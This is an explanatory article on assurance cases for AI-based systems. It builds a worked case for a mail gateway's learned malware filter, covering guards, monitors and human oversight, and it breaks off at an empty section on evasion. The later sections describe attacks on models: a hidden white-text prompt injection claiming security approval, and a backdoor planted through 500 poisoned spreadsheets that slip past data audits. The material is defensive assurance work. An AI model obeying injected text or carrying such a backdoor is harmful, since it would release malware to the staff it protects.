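# Assurance cases for AI-based systems, and machine learning as a tool for cybersecurity assurance

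## What an assurance case is and how it argues for security

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property its users depend on. Engineers call it a safety case or a security case, depending on the property. Builders, buyers and regulators use assurance cases to decide whether a system is fit for service, mostly where a failure would be expensive or fatal.

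*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces assurance cases to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Earlier law had accumulated detailed rules, usually in response to accidents, but the Act set a general goal and left those responsible to show how they met it. Safety cases became compulsory offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died on a North Sea platform. Following Lord Cullen's report on the accident, operators had to demonstrate that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in the UK now work this way.

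Security cases came later and adopted the same form. In *Security Assurance Cases*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2021) reviewed 51 papers on them and found that the pressure to adopt them is strongest in the car industry and healthcare, because of new standards and laws. The road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434, for instance, requires a "cybersecurity case".

Machine learning now affects assurance cases in two ways. Some systems that need assurance contain components that were trained on examples rather than programmed line by line, such as a filter. Some people who write and check assurance cases have also begun to use machine learning to do so.

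### Claims, arguments and evidence

The standard vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Its first part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is the data used to support the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An assurance case sets out the claim, argument and evidence, for a stated context, in a form that somebody else can audit.

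The definition also requires the argument to be "sound" in the logician's sense. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Taken literally, this is a very hard standard, because a single false premise disqualifies a case and nobody can be certain of every premise about a large system. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) replace certainty with human judgement. They ask for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the assessors have considered every credible doubt and are confident that none remains which could change the decision. Known doubts may remain if they are too small to matter.

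### Why passing a checklist is not enough

Stroud gives the example of a car that passed its MOT, the UK's annual roadworthiness inspection, in April 2026 with a certificate that noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. The car complied with the rules that day. That it is safe to drive on a motorway a month later is a separate claim, and an argument for it would have to address the nail.

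In *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, Winstead (2025), an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, ranks three grounds for confidence from weak to strong: a bare declaration, an accumulation of test results, and a reasoned argument from evidence. He still prefers a checklist where one is adequate, as it is for well-established technology with a simple design and limited consequences, because people can complete it on time. A novel system, or one whose behaviour is hard to predict and whose failure would be serious, needs an explicit argument. A system with parts of each kind can combine a checklist with an argument. Compliance can also be part of the evidence in an assurance case. The strategy that Stroud describes uses it alongside direct claims about the system's properties and a search for known classes of fault.

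The effectiveness of assurance cases is less well established than their long use might suggest. Winstead relies on a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who examined past cases and interviewed experts. They found good support for the belief that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable, but only a "maybe" on whether they offer a more efficient route to certification. These findings rest on experience and expert opinion, without a controlled comparison. There is even less evidence for security cases. Mohamad and colleagues found many papers on why they matter, but little concrete help with building and maintaining one, and little validation of the proposed methods.

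### Turning integrity into a claim that can be tested

A cybersecurity objective is a security outcome to achieve, such as the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a named asset. Integrity here means that nobody alters data or software without authority. (The "integrity levels" of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 are something else, namely degrees of confidence that a system meets a requirement for reducing risk.)

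An AI-based system is a system with at least one component produced by machine learning. One example is a company's mail gateway, together with its administrators and ordinary mail software. The gateway is a server that all outside mail passes through on its way to staff. It unpacks each message and sends every attachment to a filter, which is a model trained on a large collection of files labelled malicious or harmless. The filter scores each file. If the score is above a set threshold, the gateway quarantines the file, and only an administrator can release it. Otherwise the file goes to the inbox.

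Nobody can test the statement "The company wants to protect the integrity of its workstations", because it does not specify what to measure or what result would count as failure. A full claim, as ISO/IEC/IEEE defines it, names a property, sets limits on its value and on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within them, and states how long and under what conditions all this holds.

The top claim for the gateway could be: "For 90 days after each release of the filter, against the attacker in the threat model, at most one in a thousand malicious attachments sent to staff reaches an inbox, with 95 per cent confidence." The property is the share of these attachments that reach an inbox, and the conditions include a particular kind of attacker. The figures are only illustrative.

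The claim is narrower than the objective because web links and USB sticks can also corrupt a workstation. It is also stricter, because an attachment in an inbox does no harm until someone opens it. The company therefore still has to explain why meeting the claim serves the objective.

### What an attacker changes

Security and safety cases share most of their vocabulary. ISO/IEC/IEEE calls both hazards and threats "dangerous conditions", and both injuries and the loss of an asset "adverse consequences". An adverse consequence follows when a dangerous condition in the system coincides with the worst state of its surroundings. In a safety case this is often a matter of chance, and engineers can try to estimate how frequently it will happen, whereas an attacker brings it about deliberately. For example, if one file in a million would get past the filter, a random sender will hardly ever produce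 that file, but a determined attacker will search for it.

A failure rate therefore means little until the case also states who is trying to cause the failure. *Arguing Security*, an introductory article on security cases, calls for an analysis of the threats and the projected impact of successful attacks, either within the case or as context for developing it. The threat model provides part of this analysis by stating who may attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have.

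In the gateway's threat model, a criminal group outside the company wants to run code on a workstation and encrypt the company's files for ransom. The group can send as many messages as it likes from addresses it controls. It can tell when its code has run, and can rework a file and try again. It has no account on the gateway, no copy of the filter and no access to the training data. The case does not cover a dishonest administrator or a group that has stolen the model.

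Threats also change while the system stays the same. An argument about a mail filter can fail overnight because somebody has published a new way to hide code in a document, whereas an argument about a valve holds until the valve wears out or someone modifies the plant. This is one reason the top claim has a 90-day limit. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a wider move of this kind, from static documents to models that engineers use for decisions throughout a system's life.

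The need for secrecy can also conflict with the need to make a case auditable, because a list of the files that the filter missed would be very useful to anyone who wanted to evade it. Winstead encounters this problem in defence systems, where the need to protect both the technology and the methods of gathering information about opponents complicates the work. A security case may have to restrict some of its evidence to a small group of reviewers, leaving everyone else to rely on their judgement.

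### Two notations and five kinds of step

A long argument in prose is hard to check, and most security cases use a diagram instead. Mohamad and colleagues name two notations as the most common.

Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. In GSN, a rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim; a parallelogram, called a strategy, holds the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it; and a circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. Three more symbols record the context, the assumptions that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and the justification for a claim or strategy. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and lines with hollow ones mean "in the context of". The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. Laying out an argument this way lets a reader find the weak step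 and object to it, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, the consultancy where Stroud works, and uses three kinds of node: claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE. It limits each reasoning step to one of five shapes, called building blocks, whereas a traditional case allows any shape. Each block has a parent claim at the top, support for that claim underneath, a written justification and usually a side-claim, which states the condition on which the step depends.

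Concretion replaces a vague term with a precise one, as in the move from the integrity of workstations to the gateway's top claim. Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims, such as one for each part of the system, period of time or hazard. The gateway's claim can conveniently be split by the routes through which a malicious attachment could reach an inbox. The attachment might never reach the filter, the filter might examine it and let it through, or the filter might block it and somebody might later release it from quarantine. The side-claim is that no other route exists.

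Substitution applies a claim about one object to an equivalent one. The company tests a copy of the filter in a laboratory to support a claim about the filter in service, so the substitution is valid only if both use the same model, threshold and file-unpacking software. Calculation derives a value by arithmetic or proof. Evidence incorporation, at the bottom of the structure, links a claim to a test report or other artefact.

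Bloomfield and Rushby apply evidence in two steps, and the separation is useful well beyond their own method. The lower claim states what somebody measured, for example that a filter missed 4 of the 10,000 malicious files in a test set. The claim above it states what the measurement is supposed to mean, for example that the filter will miss at most one in a thousand of the malicious files that the attacker sends. If the test files were a random sample of what the attacker will send, four misses in 10,000 would put the true miss rate below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence. But arithmetic cannot show that the test files were such a sample.

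Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that the subclaims and the side-claim together entail the parent. If the subclaims only suggest the parent, they argue, the step is either a fallacy or lacks a subclaim, and the gap may hide a flaw. Critics coined the name "natural language deductivism" to disparage this view, but the two have adopted it with pride. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) does allow a step that falls short of entailment if its author flags it and takes special care over it, for example by using a confirmation measure, which quantifies how strongly the evidence favours the claim over its denial. A case for a learned filter will probably need this exception, since it is hard to see how any finite set of tests could entail a conclusion about files that nobody has written yet.

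### A small case for the gateway

The decomposition over routes gives three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | What it states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No attachment reaches an inbox without passing through the filter | Review of the mail routing and the gateway's code; a test file that the filter always blocks, sent by every route and inside nested archives |
| Detection | The filter misses at most one in a thousand of the malicious attachments that the attacker sends | Test on 10,000 malicious files collected after the training data ended, with 4 misses; a check that the tested filter and the filter in service are identical |
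| Quarantine | No malicious attachment leaves quarantine | Tests of who can release a file; regular audits of the release log |

Coverage and quarantine are both claims that something never happens, so the whole allowance of one in a thousand is left for the filter. In the small case, both claims are taken as settled by inspection. A fuller case would include some doubt about them, so the filter would have to meet a stricter limit to stay within the same total.

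An assurance case also needs a place for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For the gateway, one defeater is that the test files came from past campaigns, while the attacker in the threat model can alter a file until the filter passes it. The test result can still be correct, but the inference drawn from it is in doubt because files altered to pass the filter are not a random sample of past files. The problem could be severe, because an attacker who finds a single variant that gets through can send it to every member of staff, and the filter's miss rate for that campaign is then 100 per cent.

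In Assurance 2.0, a defeater can have its own sub-case supporting or opposing it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish exact defeaters, which formally negate a claim so that refuting the negation can support the claim, from exploratory ones, which raise a doubt to investigate. The gateway's defeater is exploratory. The case is unfinished until the company refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual risk. The company might refute it with evidence from people who tried to evade the filter. It might also add a guard, a simpler component that limits the effects of the filter's mistakes, and rely less on detection in the argument. SCSC also recommend that authors using GSN challenge their arguments in this way to remove bias, and the 2021 version of their standard includes symbols for doing so.

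### What the learned filter changes

Coverage and quarantine are claims about ordinary software and the people who run it. Engineers can fully specify what the gateway should do with an attachment and check the code against the specification. Detection, by contrast, relies on data-driven behaviour. Stroud, summarising Adelard's research for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists the effects of such behaviour, including a lack of complete requirements and of a direct correspondence between behaviour and design intent.

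Developers train a filter largely because nobody can describe what makes a file malicious precisely enough to program it directly. The labelled examples take the place of a specification, but they do not define what the filter should do with a file unlike any of them. The second gap is in traceability. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. The filter's behaviour emerged from the combination of data, model type and training procedure that its developers chose. If the filter lets through a spreadsheet with a hidden program in it, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

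Much of the usual practice of assurance presupposes a complete definition of the system's behaviour, which the filter lacks. Winstead recommends, among others, a claim of "intent", that the defined behaviour is correct and complete, and a claim of "correctness", that the implementation matches the definition. Neither claim can take its normal form for the filter. British nuclear practice, as Stroud presents it, relies on evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice and on checks by people independent of the manufacturer. For a learned component, he asks what would count as good practice, and whether the independent checks would be reduced to black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and observes only outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they leave systems with machine learning to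 separate papers. Their method applies well enough to coverage and quarantine. The company must find other grounds for confidence in detection, or arrange the gateway so that less depends on it.

Assuring the gateway is separate from using machine learning to do the assuring. The company could ask a large language model (LLM), a machine-learned model that generates text, to draft the case or look for mail routes that bypass the filter, even if the filter were a hand-written list of rules. A team using no AI could also write the case for the learned filter. Stroud asks regulators two separate questions: how confident should they be in assurances about AI, and how confident in assurances generated by AI? Assurances about AI are claims about a model, whereas assurances generated by AI use a model's output as part of the evidence or argument. Anyone relying on that output needs a reason to trust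 the tool, which engineers in established fields obtain through tool qualification. Both questions arise when the tool and the filter are both learned models. If they learned from similar examples, the reviewing tool may well miss the same files as the filter.

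## Limiting how much the system depends on the model

A company that cannot explain how its filter reaches a verdict can still limit the harm a wrong verdict can do. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would build the assurance case around that limit. In the version revised in June 2025, they argue that nobody understands a learned component well enough to vouch for it, so the case should depend on it as little as possible. Engineers should instead surround it with guards whose behaviour they can establish by ordinary means.

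They call this the dependability perspective, after the engineering term that covers safety, security and reliability. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose followers work on the model itself, through training, fine-tuning and testing, and count the results as evidence in the assurance case. Real cases fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much they rely on that evidence. At the dependability extreme, the gateway would have to meet its top claim even if the filter passed every file it received. Before machine learning, engineers developed very similar methods for using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

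### Why engineers need to understand the critical parts

An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and no practicable amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate by itself. Engineers therefore also examine the design. They identify the hazards, work out how the design removes or contains each one, and check that the finished code does what the design requires. If this leaves them confident that the system has few or no faults, a feasible amount of testing can provide the remaining assurance, because their understanding of the system justifies their expectation that untested cases will turn out like the tested ones.

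A neural network gives them no comparable grounds. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its examples, and the developers hope it will do as well on similar inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have begun to link particular concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but consider this some way short of what assurance requires.

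Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes two further practical difficulties. A model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so two good test results reveal little about a file that lies between them. Retraining the filter to catch a kind of spreadsheet it missed may also change its behaviour on every other kind of file, so developers have to repeat all the tests. Adelard concludes that learned components cannot at present match the reliability of conventional software.

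The gateway's claim of one failure in a thousand is far more modest than an airliner's, and Bloomfield and Rushby would call it weak assurance. They accept that sound statistical testing might support an undemanding claim if its assumptions hold, which could make their argument unnecessary for the gateway. But one of those assumptions is that future inputs will resemble past ones, and the gateway's defeater already puts that in doubt.

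If engineers cannot keep faults out of a component, they can design the system to tolerate them, or to limit the damage and recover after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on tolerance for systems with a specific function, because people can state which outcomes would be unacceptable. They give recovery a larger role for general-purpose AI, though it cannot help when a failure is irreversible.

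### What a guard has to achieve

Engineers who cannot show that a model behaves well in all circumstances can still use runtime verification, which checks its behaviour in the circumstances that arise. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The engineers do not need to know why the controller steered where it did. The assurance case needs a sub-case for the checking, another for the takeover, and an argument that joins them to the case for the whole aircraft.

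A comparable guard for the gateway would be a converter that rebuilds every incoming document with its text, figures and pictures but without anything that could run as a program. The converter must ensure that no file leaves it with runnable content, a requirement definite enough for engineers to check the code against. It does not have to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. If engineers can show that the code meets the requirement, the top claim no longer depends on the filter's miss rate.

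Bloomfield and Rushby require assurable guards to detect all the hazards and mitigate them safely, without excessive false alarms. Each part of this requirement becomes a claim that the company has to support. To detect every hazard, the converter must handle all the file formats that the gateway accepts, and the gateway must hold files in any other format. Safe mitigation requires the gateway to hold a file when the converter breaks down, rather than deliver it unconverted. False alarms matter because staff who keep receiving useless documents will press for exceptions.

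The guard also needs protection from the component it guards. Engineers call this partitioning, and in the gateway it means that no fault in the filter can switch off the converter or route files around it. A guard can also introduce hazards. It adds complexity, and because the converter has to open hostile files, a flaw in it could create a new problem for the company.

Bloomfield and Rushby call systems like the aircraft, whose guards use no machine learning, "assuredly guarded". Only these support strong claims about the whole system. If a guard depends on a learned component, some of the original uncertainty returns.

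### Layers whose failures go together

In a nuclear power station, an operational control system runs the plant. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety guarantee rests only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it reduces the number of disruptive, expensive shutdowns. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same layers for AI, with learned safety systems in the middle and a crude, thoroughly assured guard at the end.

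Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to claim higher reliability for the middle layers by multiplying their failure rates. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so different designs may fail on them together. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail only once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but there is no feasible way to validate independence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that engineers can validate modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

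Suppose the company finds the converter too disruptive and installs a sandbox, an isolated machine that opens each file the filter has passed and monitors what the file does. Suppose too that the filter misses 2 per cent of the malicious files that the attacker sends, a much worse rate than the 4 in 10,000 it missed in a test on past campaigns. The sandbox, tested separately, misses 5 per cent. All these figures are illustrative. The share of malicious files that get past both layers is

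filter's miss rate × sandbox's miss rate on the files that the filter missed.

If the misses are independent, the second factor is 5 per cent and the result is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, which is exactly the limit in the top claim. But if the sandbox misses 40 per cent of the files that get past the filter, the result is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent, eight times the limit.

| Out of 10,000 malicious files | Independent misses | Dependent misses |
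|---|---|---|
| Files that the filter misses | 200 | 200 |
| Files that both layers miss | 10 | 80 |
| Files that only the sandbox would miss | 490 | 420 |
| Sandbox's miss rate when tested alone | 5% | 5% |
| Share that reaches an inbox | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The sandbox's miss rate is 5 per cent in both columns, so the company cannot find out which column it is in by testing the sandbox separately. It has to test the sandbox on files that the filter missed. Even in the bad column, the sandbox cuts the leak from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but the company had counted on a twentyfold reduction and gets one of two and a half. If the company has no evidence about the dependence between the two, it can claim only the 2 per cent that the filter achieves alone.

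Accidental dependence between the layers comes from files that are difficult for both, such as those in an unusual format that neither product handles well. An attacker is a stronger cause of dependence. The group in the threat model can tell when its code has run, which happens only if both layers have let the file through. It builds new files from those that succeeded and drops the rest, so over time a larger share of its mail gets past both layers. The 40 per cent figure can therefore rise from month to month even though neither product has changed.

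Repeated attempts also magnify the difference. If each new file had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, a group that tried 100 files would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through. At 0.8 per cent per file, the chance would be about 55 per cent.

Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect that one file can defeat two models. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "adversarial examples", images with small, deliberate changes that people cannot see but that change a classifier's answer, and report that some of these disrupt any classifier. They are concerned with vehicles that misread the road, so the evidence applies to mail filters only by analogy, but it gives reason to doubt that a second learned filter would catch what the first misses. Adelard notes that developers can make copies of a model differ by varying the order or selection of the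 training data, but that the effect is unpredictable. It adds that if every copy learned from incorrect data or incomplete requirements, much greater diversity may be necessary.

The company can at least look for early warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring lesser claims while a system is in service, because these may fail before the main claim does. For the gateway, one such claim is that the sandbox catches at least 95 per cent of the malicious files that the filter passes. If investigations of infected workstations keep finding files that both layers passed, the company should stop relying on that figure. The converter avoids this difficulty because it never passes runnable content, regardless of which files get past the filter.

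### The AI-modulated system

The guards so far have all been software. Adelard considers a much wider "AI-modulated system", which covers all the people, procedures, data and technology in an arrangement where a learned component influences behaviour. It also includes the earlier work of collecting data and training the model. Adelard prefers "modulated" to the more usual "enabled" because "enabled" implies that adding AI was an improvement. For the gateway, the system would include the administrators who release files from quarantine, the supplier who trains the filter and whoever decides when to install a new version.

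Adelard expects little confidence in the AI component itself, so it bases most of the justification on the wider system. It proposes three claims about a failure of the AI. The first is that the system can tolerate the failure, because nothing the component produces could lead to a hazard. The second is that other components or people will prevent the hazard. The third is that some risk is acceptable, because the AI removes greater risks and the total is as low as reasonably practicable. An assurance case may use different claims for different hazards.

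Tolerance gives the simplest argument, but it is harder to establish than it looks. A learned component that only writes logs can still affect safety if an operator acts on them. Adelard also observes that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator with the same limits would be safe too. The case must therefore show separately that the AI is worth having. With the converter in place, the company would have to show this for its filter. It might argue that the filter spares staff a great deal of junk, a benefit unrelated to the top claim.

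If tolerance is not available, the system needs supervision. Adelard describes three kinds of automated monitor:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs are of a kind the component can handle. Limits on file type or size are easy to enforce, but whether a file resembles the training data is a judgement that itself depends on the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for this.
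- Health monitors track the component's internal state, often through a confidence score. The score usually comes from the model or depends on its outputs, so it shares many of the model's weaknesses, and nobody should read it as a probability.
- Behaviour monitors check outputs against limits known to be safe, and come closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

A behaviour monitor on the filter's output would achieve little, because the output is only a score and every score is permissible, so the gateway's guard has to act on the file. Each monitor also needs a plan for when it detects a problem. Conventional equipment might switch to a backup, but AI often does a job that no conventional backup could do, so control usually passes to a person.

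### People as guards

Adelard distinguishes three degrees of human oversight. A person may be "in command", so that the AI acts only on request; "in the loop", mediating all decisions or only the key ones; or "on the loop", supervising and stepping in when necessary. Adelard considers "in the loop" the most realistic for nuclear uses, although it does not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data.

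The gateway's administrators decide whether to release files from quarantine, but nobody looks at the files that the filter passes before they are delivered. The administrators can therefore correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses, which are the failures counted in the top claim. More vigilance would not help, because a miss usually leaves nothing to notice at the time. Adelard warns more generally that a wrong but plausible output may have no observable symptom.

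People's ability to intervene is weak evidence of safety unless they would also recognise that something is wrong and bring the system to a safe state in time. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the well-known tendency of operators either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. Adelard adds that operators of a sensor with many false positives may learn to disregard a genuine alarm. An administrator who has released 200 harmless invoices this month may well release the next file without much thought. This risk is a good reason to reopen the quarantine claim, which the small case in the previous section treated as settled by inspection.

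Using a person as a guard can also be unfair to that person. Adelard notes that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take responsibility for errors that the person had no straightforward way to identify. An assurance case that names a human guard should specify what information that person gets, how much time they have and what they can stop.

### Where guards are hard to find

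The dependability perspective can be criticized because some tasks have no simple guard. The clearest example is a general-purpose LLM, whose hazards depend on what people use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a model that rewrites text on request, where a guard may be unable to detect whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. They concede that general rules built into such a guard provide neither automated protection nor assurance.

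Adelard suggests narrowing the task. An application that gives medical advice never needs its LLM to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests. Sometimes developers can change the whole plan, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of a shared street. Some work is also easier to check than to do. If conventional tools can verify a design, it does not matter how the AI arrived at it, and Adelard is prepared to accept a high failure rate in such cases. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) is similarly cautious about adoption and sets out deployment in stages, beginning with systems that pose minimal safety risk.

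Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of an easier remedy, training the safeguards into the model. An internal guardrail relies on the same picture of the world as the model, so if that picture is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. In the gateway calculation, the 40 per cent could be much closer to 100. They accept that internal guardrails may help, but argue that no one can assure the benefit. They also fear that as models improve, developers will come to trust them and remove the external checks.

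A harder problem is that a guard may need to perceive its surroundings as well as the model does. A guard in a self-driving car can use the laws of motion to check a planned manoeuvre, but it also needs to know where other road users are, and that information comes from learned perception. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never established her path. A guard that relied on that information to check the car's planned manoeuvre would have been of little use.

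Bloomfield and Rushby propose a guard that needs less information. It could treat everything ahead as an unidentified obstacle with a wide margin around it, or the car could carry several simple guards, each for a particular kind of driving. They admit that they are undecided, because guards without AI may be too crude to accept and guards with AI cannot be assured. The sandbox has the same weakness, since deciding whether a program's behaviour is malicious is nearly as hard as the filter's own task. The converter avoids this problem only because its task is easier.

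Adelard accepts that tighter limits make a system easier to monitor but remove some of the reason for using AI. The difficulty is finding limits within which the system is both safe and effective. Suppose the finance department needs spreadsheets that contain working programs, so the company exempts its mailboxes from conversion and relies on the filter and the sandbox there. If a tenth of the malicious attachments go to finance and 0.8 per cent of those get through, the total is 0.08 per cent of all malicious attachments, and the top claim holds again.

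That result depends on the attacker not knowing who is exempt. An attacker who finds out can send all the files to finance, and the rate returns to 0.8 per cent. The company should therefore make a separate claim for the exempt mailboxes that does not rely on the converter. To support that claim, the company will need evidence about the filter itself, starting with how its developers trained it and tried to defeat it.

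## Arguing from how the model was trained and attacked

Before a filter is installed, people collect and label the files it will learn from, train several versions, pick one and try to break it. Each step leaves records. Supporters of a second view of assurance argue that the evidence in these records can justify a claim about the model itself, provided that each step has its own claim and these claims together support the one the company needs.

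The most developed method of this kind is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Each of the six stages of AMLAS comes with a GSN pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks for the team to fill in.

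| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements given to it, in the environment described | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable targets for the model capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and check the model | Log of how the team produced the data; checks for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
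| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the training procedure suit the targets, and the chosen model meets them in internal tests | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the targets on inputs that played no part in its development | Tests on separate data; mathematical proof where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The installed model still meets the safety requirements | Checks of hardware and software; integration tests; plans for monitoring |

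In the example, scoping produces requirements that do not mention machine learning. One is that the component must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The team then turns the requirements into a target for mean average precision, a standard score that combines how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it places them. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. A score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95 per cent of frames, so the team has to justify the threshold. Because the score is an average, a detector can reach 0.90 and still miss a particular sign in every frame.

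The images in the example come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not use. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. The developers start from a network that already works in a self-driving truck, train many candidates and choose one for its balance of missed signs and false detections. They never see the verification data, which deliberately contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5, so the team must argue that real fog will stay below that level. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on the car's own hardware.

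### Claims for four kinds of attack

AMLAS is a safety method, and the difficult inputs it covers come from weather, wear and chance. Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with an "adversarial mindset", but an attacker can also interfere at stages where the AMLAS patterns deal only with mistakes. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a framework with threat modelling, attack tests and audits throughout a system's life. The framework is conceptual, and they have not yet validated it in practice.

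A security case needs a separate claim for each way of attacking the model, because each attack requires different evidence. The claims in this table are illustrative.

| Attack | Claim | Suitable evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: planting files in the training data | Nobody outside the supplier can use planted files to make the filter pass a chosen kind of malicious file | Record of each file's origin; limits on what one source can contribute; retraining without a source to see if verdicts change | Planted files can be genuine and correctly labelled, so quality checks miss them |
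| Evasion: altering a file until the model misjudges it | With the access in the threat model and a stated number of attempts, an attacker cannot turn a blocked file into a working one that passes | Attack exercise by skilled people; proofs about particular alterations | The real attacker may use a method that nobody tried |
| Extraction: recovering private training data from a model's answers | Someone who submits files and sees the verdicts can do little better than guess whether a given document was in the training data | Tests with documents known to be in or out of the data; a training method with a proven limit on each record's influence | A good average can hide a few unusual documents that the model has memorised |
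| Prompt injection: hiding instructions in text that an LLM reads | No text in a message or attachment can cause the LLM to release a file | Tests with hidden instructions; a check that the LLM has no permission to release files | A new wording may succeed where the tested ones failed |

Extraction of training data is a concern for the gateway if the supplier trained the filter on the company's own contracts and invoices. One source of evidence is differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise and gives a proven limit on how much any single record can affect the model. But a contract that two legal teams passed back and forth may be in the training data forty times, and the limit on the combined effect of those copies is weaker than the limit for one record.

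The filter follows no instructions, so prompt injection does not affect it. If the company added an LLM to read the covering message and judge whether the attachment was expected, a sender could write, in white text on a white background, that the security team had already approved the file. The LLM receives the company's instructions and the sender's text as one stream of words, so tests alone would be weak support for the claim. Limits on the LLM's permissions would support it better. If the LLM can recommend quarantine but cannot release anything, a successful injection removes only the extra check that the LLM added.

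### Poisoning the mail filter

The gateway's threat model assumes that the criminal group has no access to the training data. But suppose the supplier retrains the filter every quarter on attachments its customers received, and labels a file harmless if an administrator released it or the gateway delivered it without complaint. The group could then add to the training data by sending mail.

A group of attackers sends a malware filter 500 harmless spreadsheets, each with the same unusual entry in a hidden field. The next version of the filter may learn to treat that entry as a sign of a harmless file. The group then puts the entry in a spreadsheet that contains malicious code. Security researchers call this kind of planted trigger a backdoor.

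The AMLAS data checks could easily miss it. The planted files are relevant, since customers received them, and every label is correct. If the training set holds a million files, the planted ones make up 0.05 per cent of it, and a random audit of 1,000 files has about a 61 per cent chance of including none of them. Verification would not help either, because none of the 10,000 malicious test files contains the entry. The new filter could again miss only four of them.

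The case therefore needs evidence about who could have influenced each file. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes trusted sources and guarantees that nobody has altered data in transit among its methods for assuring data. Here, though, the files arrive intact from customers the supplier trusts, and the supplier should distrust whoever wrote to those customers.

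The supplier could limit each sender's contribution, but the group controls many addresses. It could also divide the training data among 101 filters and take a majority vote. If the planted files reached only 20 of the filters, they could change at most 20 votes, so a verdict of 71 to 30 or wider would not change. This guarantee is provable whatever the files look like, but 500 files spread at random would reach nearly all 101 filters. The simplest remedy is to stop training on received mail. The claim would then rest on an inspection of the supplier's procedures, but the filter would learn less about the documents its customers exchange.

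### Evading the mail filter

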